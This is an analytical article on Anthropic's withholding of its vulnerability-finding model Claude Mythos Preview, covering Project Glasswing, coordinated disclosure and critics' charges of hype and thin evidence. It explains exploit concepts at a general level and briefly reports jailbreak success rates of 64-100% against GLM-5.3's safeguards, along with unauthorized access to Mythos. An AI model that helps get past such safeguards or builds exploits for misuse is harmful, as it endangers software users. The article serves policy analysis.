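# Anthropic's Defense of Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

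## What Anthropic announced and what it withheld

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the American AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could do serious damage with it. Through a program named Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could repair their code before attackers had a comparable tool.

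No major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Some officials and security experts welcomed Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Others, including the head of OpenAI, called the company's warning exaggerated or self-serving. Much of the argument depends on what Anthropic withheld and from whom.

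### The leak of 26 March

The public learned of the model twelve days early because of a mistake. Anthropic ran its website on a content management system that made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. The Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company seemed to have forgotten to change it for some documents, so anyone who knew how to query the system could fetch them without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the material for Fortune, found close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were discarded images and banners, but one was a draft blog post announcing a model named Claude Mythos.

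*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described the draft, which introduced Capybara, a tier bigger and more expensive than Opus, then the largest of Anthropic's three model sizes. Capybara was apparently a second name for the same model. According to the draft, the model scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best until then, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft called it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted that other models would follow that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore planned to begin with early access for organizations, to give them "a head start" in strengthening their code.

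So Anthropic already planned to give defenders access first before any outsider had reacted to the model. The draft was launch copy, though, written for customers, with headings and a publication date. It also gave cost as a more ordinary reason for going slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes the drafts as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and saying that Anthropic was working to make it more efficient "before any general release". In March, then, the company still left open a general release once the model cost less to run.

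When Fortune called, Anthropic closed the file store and confirmed that the model existed. A spokesperson called it "a step change" and the most capable model the company had built, and said Anthropic was "being deliberate about how we release it". The spokesperson also described testing with a small group of early customers as standard industry practice. Anthropic blamed human error for the leak, which it said had exposed no customer data, AI systems or core infrastructure. In the statements Fortune printed, Anthropic did not say that it would keep the model from the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the leak led the company to bring its official announcement forward to 7 April.

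### Flaws, exploits and patches

Readers need a few terms from computer security to understand the announcement, and an invented example can help explain them. Suppose a small firm writes a program that lets patients book dental appointments online. The program reserves memory for a name of up to 64 characters but never checks whether the name entered is longer. When a patient accidentally pastes in a whole paragraph, the extra characters overwrite neighboring memory and the program crashes.

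The missing check is a vulnerability, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a weakness that someone may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. It is a zero-day as long as the firm does not know about it and so has no fix, because the developers have had zero days to repair it. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack* defines such an attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability.

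An attacker can cause a nuisance by crashing the booking program, but taking it over is much harder. The attacker must work out exactly which characters to send so that the spillover replaces an address the program is about to jump to with one the attacker has chosen. Modern systems shuffle the layout of memory and add guard values to make such attempts fail. An exploit is a working method that gets past these defenses and, for example, copies the patients' records.

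Finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it are separate skills. A user may find a vulnerability just by noticing that [something seems out of place], but finding one can also take months of targeted testing.

 

CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the handling of such flaws, counts both as discovery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that after finding a weakness, an attacker also needs the skill to design an exploit for it.

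Anthropic's own tests show the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In FreeBSD, an operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that gave an attacker with no account on a server complete control of it. In the Linux kernel, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but, after several thousand scans, could not exploit any of them. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit development was what worried Anthropic most.

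A programmer at the booking firm adds the missing check and sends out a corrected version, called a patch. The patch protects only the dentists who install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the hole, so publishing a fix can put dentists who are slow to install it in more danger than before.

This is why the order in which people learn of a flaw matters. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the usual practice, in which finders, developers and sometimes a coordinator share information about a flaw and then publish it, ideally with a fix. In the invented case, the finder writes privately to the firm, waits for the patch, and publishes the details. If the firm does nothing, the finder publishes anyway after a deadline, typically 90 days.

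### The three documents of 7 April

The first document, the public announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic had used the model over a few weeks to identify thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It gave three examples that developers had already patched: the FFmpeg flaw, a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and a chain of Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". News reports often put the decision more dramatically, as "too dangerous to release".

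Carlini and colleagues described the method in a technical post. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. A second instance of the model then judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and interesting. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to developers.

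That last step was slow, and by April the contractors had reviewed only 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of those reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these results to the rest of the thousands in the headline number, and wrote that they could not be certain of the severity.

They also withheld the details of most of the flaws, because developers had not yet patched over 99% of them. In place of some details they published hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly work back from it to the contents, or make a different file that produces the same string, so a published hash fixes what the file was on that date. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this proves nothing about what a file contains until its owner releases it. They promised to release each one no later than 90 plus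 45 days after reporting the flaw to the developer. For anything reported by 7 April, that meant 20 August at the latest. (Anthropic has since set shorter limits for flaws it reports from January 2027, of 30 days for the most serious and 45 for others, in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.)

The third document was a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model's abilities and safety. Digital Watch puts its length at 244 pages. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) that this was the first it had published for a model it was not putting on general sale. Its staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. The evaluation groups METR and Epoch AI had tested the model before the announcement, and Anthropic had also given it to government organizations for testing.

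Anthropic wrote in a footnote in the card that its decision against general release did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic chose to limit access and could have released the model without breaking that policy. Some accounts obscure this, including Digital Watch's, which presents the handling of Mythos as structured by the policy.

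### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic listed itself as the twelfth partner. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan their own products and open-source code. The terms restricted everyone to cybersecurity work.

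The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants to run Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD cost them under $20,000. At that rate, the full $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

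Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. A job in which the model read a million tokens of code and wrote 100,000 would cost $37.50.

Anthropic monitored participants' use of the model with classifiers, which are automated detectors of misuse, but did not block any exchanges based on them, so that defenders could work freely. The classifiers covered clearly prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses with some legitimate purposes such as exploit development, and common security tasks such as looking for flaws. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk uses such as exploit development.

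Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, or by 6 July. The partners were not initially expected to publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic loosened the confidentiality agreements in May. A spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for the agreements, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

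Anthropic withheld general access to Mythos Preview. Ordinary subscribers and developers with standard accounts could not use it at any price. The decision applied only to this model. The company wrote on 7 April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. In June it released one, Fable 5, to the public while keeping Mythos 5 for vetted partners, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic also withheld the details of unpatched flaws, but ordinary disclosure practice would have kept those private even if Mythos Preview had gone on sale immediately.

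Anthropic gave access to partners who would later pay for the model, and it published the model's test scores and its method. Carlini and colleagues also published step-by-step accounts of two Linux exploits for flaws that developers had patched more than a year earlier. A security researcher outside the program could read this material in April but could not run the same tests on the model.

### The exchange in April 2026

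- 7 April: Anthropic published the three documents. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major Wall Street banks to discuss the risks, according to Digital Watch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported on the alarm among security specialists.
- 9 April: The AI researcher Yann LeCun, replying to a post by the security company AISLE, dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion", as NewsX reported.
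- Mid-April: The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It found a step up over earlier models. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks.
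- 17 April: The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for urgent international cooperation, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*.
- 21 April: Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.
- The same week: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted rollout "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast, in remarks quoted by Business Today (2026).
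- 23 April: Fortune (2026) reported on the security consequences after unauthorized users gained access to the model.

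## Anthropic's case for limiting access

Anthropic did not publish its reasons as a single argument. They appear in pieces across the announcement, the technical post and the system card of 7 April, and its staff added to them in later months. Put in order, and kept close to the company's own terms, they run like this:

1. Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (a claim of fact).
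2. If anyone could use it, criminals and hostile states would, and the damage could be severe (a forecast).
3. Safeguards able to block such use are not ready (a claim of fact).
4. Other developers will soon have similar models, and some of them may not take care over who uses them (a forecast).
5. Defenders with early access can repair enough important software to make a difference (a forecast).
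6. Reducing the damage is worth making everyone else wait for the model (a judgment of value).

Therefore defenders should get the model first, and general release should wait for safeguards.

Anthropic stated the first four premises more or less outright and mostly took the last two for granted. The two halves of the conclusion depend on different premises. If the model is dangerous and the wait is worth it, holding the model back until safeguards are ready would make sense even if Anthropic had no competitors. Getting it to defenders quickly makes sense only if competitors are coming.

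### What happens if a premise is false

Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's skill at both finding and exploiting flaws, but its case for withholding the model rests almost entirely on exploiting them. Models already on sale could find serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with Claude Opus 4.6, which attackers could also buy and which had found high-severity and critical flaws "almost everywhere we looked". In May, Cheng and colleagues called exploit development "one of our primary motivations" for the limited rollout. They were worried because Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a primitive (a small, dependable ability, such as reading memory that should be off limits) and then combine primitives into a complete attack. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* also singles out "exploit reasoning" as the skill with the most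 potential for misuse. If the model had been good only at finding flaws, most of the argument for withholding it would fail, because an attacker who bought it would still have needed an expert to write the exploit.

Attackers' motives are easy to establish. Anthropic pointed to state-sponsored attacks from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and guessed that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year. It is harder to show how much a better model would add to this. Anthropic argued that many flaws had survived for years because few people had the expertise to find and exploit them, and that AI models had made this expertise cheap. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. One of the Linux exploits took under a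 day and cost less than $2,000. The story about the engineers is an anecdote with no success rate, and the outside testers quoted in Anthropic's system card confirmed only that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks. If criminals already get what they want with stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws, withholding the model prevents less harm than Anthropic supposed, while the public still goes without it.

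Outsiders had the least evidence about safeguards, because only Anthropic knew how well its filters worked in April. If they were already good enough, the company could have sold the model with exploit requests blocked, much as it did with Fable 5 two months later. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had waited for stronger safeguards and lost much of its lead over competitors by doing so. That fits the premise that the filters were not ready in April, but it is the company's own account of its motives, given six months later.

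Early access helps only if maintainers read the vulnerability reports and fix the software. If defenders can't make repairs much faster than before, they will end their head start with a long list of known vulnerabilities and not be much safer.

Anthropic presented the decision as a security measure, which makes the value judgment in it easy to miss. Because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, withholding its hacking skill also meant withholding its help with programming and research, and Anthropic acknowledged the "myriad other benefits" that such models would bring. The company also chose to first protect organizations whose systems make up a large part of what attackers can reach, so small firms, such as one with a dental booking program, had to wait. It described the matter as a security priority for democratic states and wrote that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead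 in AI. Someone could accept all of Anthropic's facts and forecasts and still reject its conclusion, for example because they think no company should make this choice alone.

Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which published the April tests, was the company's witness at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). He told the Council that Anthropic welcomes "smart regulation" and that state and local governments have a role in developing it (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). He also said, "We have to work relentlessly to do the science of mitigating the risks."

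The remarks by Graham that Izaguirre quotes are about AI in general and do not mention Mythos Preview. They fit the April argument in one respect, because Graham treated protection against misuse as unfinished work, but they add no evidence on whether the April decision was right. At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, said that AI companies move fast, break things and fix them later, which is roughly the opposite of what Anthropic says it did in April.

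### Why rivals had to be close, but not too close

If no other developer could match Mythos Preview for ten years, Anthropic could keep the model on its own servers and take its time building safeguards. Attackers would have nothing comparable, so old flaws would not need urgent repair, and giving some fifty organizations access would create fifty places where an intruder might reach the model. Anthropic would still have a reason to withhold the model, but the only reason left for Project Glasswing would be the ordinary benefit of better software.

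If a competitor began selling an equally capable model next week with no safeguards, withholding Mythos Preview would stop nobody. It might even do harm, because attackers would have a capability that defenders outside the program could not get from Anthropic.

So the argument works only if rivals are close enough to catching up that repairs are urgent, but far enough behind that defenders can finish a good part of them first. Anthropic allowed 135 days (90 plus 45) before publishing a flaw's details, which gives a rough idea of how much time defenders need. If the booking firm took all 135 days to write its patch and a competitor caught up after three months, the flaw would still be unpatched. The dentists would also still have to install the patch once it was written.

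Carlini and colleagues also expected that language models would eventually help defenders more than attackers. They cited the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Defenders now rely on fuzzers to test important open-source code. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might have the advantage in the short term if developers were careless about releases, and they warned that the transition could be "tumultuous regardless". The case for a temporary restriction depends on defenders benefiting more in the long run, because otherwise it would make little sense to wait a few months and then sell the model.

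### The forecasts

On 7 April Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but gave no date for when rivals would have them. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says the company expects the capabilities to be widely accessible "within months".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more specific on 13 April at a conference in Washington. "This is not a special model," he said, as quoted in Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). He expected other companies to have systems just like it in a few months. "A year to a year and a half later," he said, there would be open-weight models from China with the same capabilities. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it or block them.

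Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) shortened this to Chinese open-source models within a year and a half, or by October 2027. The fuller quotation suggests that Clark was counting from the arrival of the first rivals, in which case the Chinese models would come between the middle of 2027 and early 2028.

On 22 May Cheng and colleagues predicted that Mythos-level models would become widely available in the next 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. They did not say whether they meant open-weight models or commercial ones with safeguards. But they expected this availability to greatly reduce the expertise needed to develop exploits, which suggests they meant models that would do such work for ordinary users. If so, their forecast was considerably more urgent than Clark's.

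Both forecasts were too slow. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that comparable models "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that a competitor released a dangerous model without proper protection, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published on 17 September. GLM-5.3 may still be somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview at exploits. Constantin reports that, in Anthropic's view, it "nearly matches" Mythos Preview.

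Clark had expected a Chinese open-weight model to take at least a year, but one came in about five months. This is good evidence for the premise that others were close behind, but it casts some doubt on the premise about repairs. The American assessment came 163 days after the announcement, only four weeks longer than the 135-day limit for a single flaw reported on the first day. There was less time to repair flaws that partners found in June or July.

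### The plan for safeguards

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had never explicitly trained the model to be good at hacking. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone, which also made the model better at patching. Training it to be worse at hacking would probably have damaged what customers wanted to pay for, so Anthropic planned to leave the skill in and control who could use it and for what.

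Anthropic relied mainly on small detectors, which it called probe classifiers, that monitor a model's internal activity as it handles a request. For general release, Anthropic planned to have them block most exploit requests but allow ordinary searches for flaws, because it saw the danger mainly in exploits.

Anthropic planned to launch the new safeguards first on an upcoming Claude Opus model that was less dangerous than Mythos Preview. An attack that a classifier misses does less harm on a weaker model, and a large number of ordinary customers will soon complain if the classifier blocks innocent work. A trial with the Glasswing partners alone would have taught the company less because they were few, carefully vetted, and presumably not trying to sneak attacks past the classifier.

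But some requests can be told apart only by who is asking. A tester hired by the booking firm to break into its software may ask for the same exploit as a thief who wants the patients' records. Anthropic therefore promised a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply for exemptions from blocks that interfered with legitimate work. By 22 May the program was running, and Cheng and colleagues explained that it let the company block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off defenders.

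Over the following months this arrangement became normal. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes Fable 5, the public model released in June, as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic expanded the verification program to three levels of access, with fewer blocks for professionals who qualify, and announced that Glasswing members would move into one of them. In April the company had picked the organizations that could use such a model at all, but by October most people could use one in some form and the company was deciding who could use it with fewer restrictions.

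The announcement said Anthropic needed "to make progress" on safeguards, but it did not say how many attacks they would have to stop before general release, or how anyone would check. This made it hard to hold the company to its plan, since outsiders in April could not tell when the wait should end. Later results are somewhat encouraging. The simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed when Fasano and colleagues tried them against safeguarded Claude models, although these were again Anthropic's tests of its own product. Filters on Claude also do not affect what people do with a Chinese model they run themselves.

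### A turning point that was "not special"

Carlini and colleagues called the model "a watershed moment for security". Six days later, Clark said it was not special. Together, the statements might suggest that Anthropic wanted to present its product as extraordinary, but also as too ordinary for anyone to blame the company for building it.

But Carlini and colleagues were comparing Mythos Preview with the models before it, while Clark was comparing it with the models about to follow. The first model to pass some threshold can be very different from its predecessors and very similar to its successors. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a few months earlier models could exploit only fairly simple flaws, and that a few months before that they could not find any nontrivial ones. Carlini and colleagues also saw no reason for progress to stop at Mythos Preview.

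A LessWrong post, *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible if they'd developed Mythos*, describes the pattern as "gradually, then suddenly". A hypothetical example shows how steady progress can produce a sudden change. If an exploit takes five independent steps, all of which must work, a model that gets each step right 40% of the time completes the exploit 0.4⁵ of the time, or about 1%. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 33%. Doubling the success rate at each step therefore multiplies the overall success rate by 32. Cheng and colleagues had a similar concern, fearing the combination of steps more than any single step. This effect would help to explain jumps like the one in Anthropic's Firefox test, from 2 working exploits with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview.

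Other developers who make the same steady progress on the steps will see the same jump. According to Washington Technology, Clark said Anthropic's earlier work had led it to expect such capabilities to be "inherent" in its next really big model, without any special effort to draw them out. If the danger comes from a field-wide trend, Clark's remark supports the case for giving defenders a head start, because it explains why they had so little time.

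This defense supports the claim that withholding one model delayed the danger, but not that it removed the danger. It also depends on Mythos Preview having been clearly ahead in April. If a competitor's public model had already passed the same threshold, attackers could have used that one, and the restriction would not have helped defenders. Mythos Preview's lead may have been small in some areas. On one of the benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues described in May, a second model could also frequently build exploits for the Linux kernel.

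In June, more than 100 security experts and executives asked the US government to lift a directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had led Anthropic to switch both models off for all its customers. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They argued that taking the best defensive tools away without a good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. They sent the letter two months after Anthropic's April decision to withhold Mythos Preview, and it dealt with later models, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview was unique at the time.

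## The critics' case and Anthropic's direct replies

Critics began responding to Anthropic within two days of the announcement, and they usually mixed several complaints together. "Marketing hype", for example, can mean that the model was less capable than Anthropic said, or that Anthropic was using accurate claims about the model to sell it. These are different complaints, because a company can exaggerate unintentionally and a true warning can still bring in money. The critics made four separate charges: that Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do, that it published too little for anyone to judge its claims, that it issued the warning to win customers and investors, and that it took too much power for itself by choosing who got the model.

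Some of the critics' charges conflict. If small, free models can do what Mythos Preview does, then a company left out of Project Glasswing has lost very little, and Anthropic has gained very little power by excluding it. The charge that the restriction made Anthropic dangerously powerful depends on the model having unusual capabilities.

Anthropic's staff made several general statements explaining the decision in April and May, and parts of these are relevant to each charge. But Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to Altman, Marcus or any other leading critic by name in those months.

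### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that the "Mythos drama" was "BS from self-delusion", NewsX reported on 9 April. He was replying to the security company AISLE, which had given small models the relevant pieces of code and found that they reproduced much of Anthropic's showcase analysis. LeCun was accusing Anthropic of fooling itself, which is close to the opposite of accusing it of a clever sales trick.

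LeCun has a stake in the question because he founded AMI Labs, which is looking for an alternative to large language models. In a talk covered by French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through these models, but granted that they are superhuman at some coding. Breaking into software is largely a coding skill, so LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence and Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview could both be true.

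Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing (a protection that confines a program's faults) turned off, which made its task easier than a real attacker's. He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setup, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. He wrote that he felt "to a certain degree" that "we were played".

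Marcus conceded, however, that Mythos Preview was more sophisticated than the small models, and he called the demonstration "definitely proof of concept" that regulation and technical defenses needed work. He denied that there was an immediate threat to the public. Anthropic was mostly warning about what would happen if such a model became widely available, so the two positions are closer than Marcus's title suggests.

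In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the most detailed argument. Like Marcus, he started from a column by Thomas Friedman of the New York Times, who had written that a freely available Mythos would let every criminal and every country hack any major infrastructure. Some of the exaggeration the two critics attacked was therefore Friedman's. Anthropic had made a narrower, though still alarming, claim that its model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

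Newport mainly argued that none of this was new. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, while the older GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Mythos Preview could also find flaws by itself, but Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 exploitable zero-days. Newport wrote that the 7 April announcement was nearly the same statement with "thousands" in place of 500.

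Newport pointed to a cybersecurity benchmark on which Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, and called the difference solid incremental progress. The improvement looks larger when measured by the share of tasks failed, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Neither comparison shows how much more damage a criminal could do with the better model.

Newport also focused mainly on vulnerability discovery, whereas Anthropic's case for withholding the model rests on exploit development. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the number of working exploits rose from 2 to 181, which is hard to describe as incremental. Newport answered that the test disabled common security features and used flaws that Opus had already found, a point he took from the researcher Philo Groves by way of Marcus.

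He also made a criticism that deserves more attention than he gave it. A week before the announcement, Anthropic had accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and outside researchers quickly found serious vulnerabilities in it. Anthropic's staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview by then, so it is fair to ask why the company had not found those flaws first. It may not have looked for them, or it may have found them but not yet fixed them.

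Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until outsiders can verify them. He did not quite follow this rule, because he used Anthropic's own benchmark scores to show that progress was incremental. He has no competing model to sell, but he writes for readers "seeking depth in a distracted world", and a calming account of AI news probably suits them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was more guarded than the title of his interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, suggests. In the video, he said Anthropic was persuading people that the model was an amazing step change when the evidence so far was "that it might not be". According to the summary beside the video, which is stronger, Schneier said many smaller models are just as capable. Newport also quotes him as saying, "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found," which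 is again a claim about finding flaws.

Several of these critics relied on the same experiment. Newport cited the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, for one test of small models, and the researcher Stanislav Fort for another. A reader pointed out below the article that both men were describing the same test, which Fort had done with the security company AISLE. LeCun's post also relied on it, and Marcus's point about open-weight models apparently did too. So a good part of the case made in April that Anthropic was exaggerating depended on this one test, and on whether a model that can spot a flaw in a short piece of code could also find it in a whole program.

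Newport went beyond what AISLE's test supported when he suggested that Mythos Preview might be better understood as Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. AISI tested Mythos Preview itself and found it a step up from earlier models. This finding doesn't justify Friedman's column, but it is the kind of outside evidence Newport was asking for, and it counts against his suggestion.

Anthropic's first public statement relevant to the charge came on 13 April, when Jack Clark said that Mythos was "not a special model". He did not mention any critic, but he gave up part of what the critics were attacking, the idea that Anthropic had something nobody else could build.

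Dario Amodei came closer to a direct answer on 5 May, at an event in New York with Jamie Dimon, JPMorganChase's chief executive. The moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that neither man would say yes or no. Amodei called the risks "very real" and then spent several minutes explaining how things could end up better than before if everyone responded correctly.

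He did offer some evidence. About six months earlier, he said, Anthropic had detected the first attempts by Chinese state-linked hackers to attack American technology companies using Claude. He also said that a previous model had found roughly 20 vulnerabilities in Firefox three months earlier, and that Mythos Preview had now found almost 300. These figures are rough, since American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* reports that he said about 30 for the earlier model, and Mozilla counted 271 for Mythos Preview, but even going from 30 to 271 is a ninefold increase.

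That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks Mythos Preview was barely better at finding flaws, though in the remarks these two reports quote, Amodei did not say whether Anthropic had put the same effort into both searches. The answer does not cover exploits. Amodei also guessed that other American developers were one to three months behind and Chinese developers perhaps six to twelve. A company that wanted to exaggerate its lead would be unlikely to volunteer the estimate of one to three months, but a short lead also made the warning sound more urgent.

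### Was there enough evidence to judge?

A skeptic can make this charge without judging how capable the model was. Anthropic asked governments, banks and software maintainers to act on a claim about the model when they could neither use it nor check the claim.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, detailed the complaint in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. He searched the system card for the "thousands" of zero-days that the press kept repeating. The word appears once in 244 pages, where it refers to transcripts that Anthropic reviewed while testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The cybersecurity section takes up seven pages, less than 3% of the document. Ottenheimer found no count of zero-days in it, no list of flaws by public catalog number, no breakdown by severity, no disclosure timeline, no false-positive rate and no table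 of flaws that vendors had confirmed as new.

The false-positive rate is probably the most important omission, because readers can't infer it from the number of flaws reported. A tool that reports a thousand flaws is extraordinary if only fifty are false alarms. If nine hundred turn out to be harmless or imaginary, the total is misleading, and maintainers would spend most of their time on reports that lead nowhere.

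Ottenheimer knew that Anthropic had published the number elsewhere, in the Glasswing announcement and the technical post. The technical post gives two of the things he wanted, a disclosure deadline and the contractors' severity ratings. But agreement about severity does not measure the false-positive rate. The contractors also saw only the most serious reports, which the model had already filtered, so nobody can safely apply their results to thousands of others.

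The contents page of Anthropic's system card lists two standard benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, along with a Firefox test and a short part on other external testing. In the section covering these tests, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models. Scores for the best OpenAI and Google models would have helped readers judge whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of the field or only of Anthropic's previous products. Running the same tests on models already on sale would not have exposed any unpatched software.

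Some of the complaints went too far. Around 22 April, Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that there was still no independent way to verify Anthropic's claims, but AISI had published its own results about a week earlier. The public could not verify the claims, and AISI had checked the model's ability to carry out attacks but not the thousands of flaws.

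Dimon, whose bank had been in Project Glasswing from the start, also asked for more detail. At the event on 5 May, he said the right thing for Amodei and Anthropic was "to lay it out, give people a chance to study it", as Banking Dive reported. He wanted people to understand the vulnerabilities and plan for them. Because Dimon took the danger seriously, his request suggests that more detail would have been useful even to people who already believed Anthropic.

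Amodei addressed the lack of detail that day in a general statement, not in reply to Ottenheimer. He said Anthropic had not announced many of its findings because "only a small fraction have been fixed". This is a good reason to withhold any description that would help an attacker find an unfixed flaw, including some items on Ottenheimer's list, such as the catalog numbers. But it does not justify withholding totals by severity or the share of reports that proved false.

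Amodei's figures on 5 May show why critics wanted a published count. According to Lichtenberg, he said that Anthropic had found "thousands, probably by now tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities outside Firefox. At another point he said, without the qualifier, "We've identified these tens of thousands of vulnerabilities." In April, the contractors had reviewed fewer than 200 reports.

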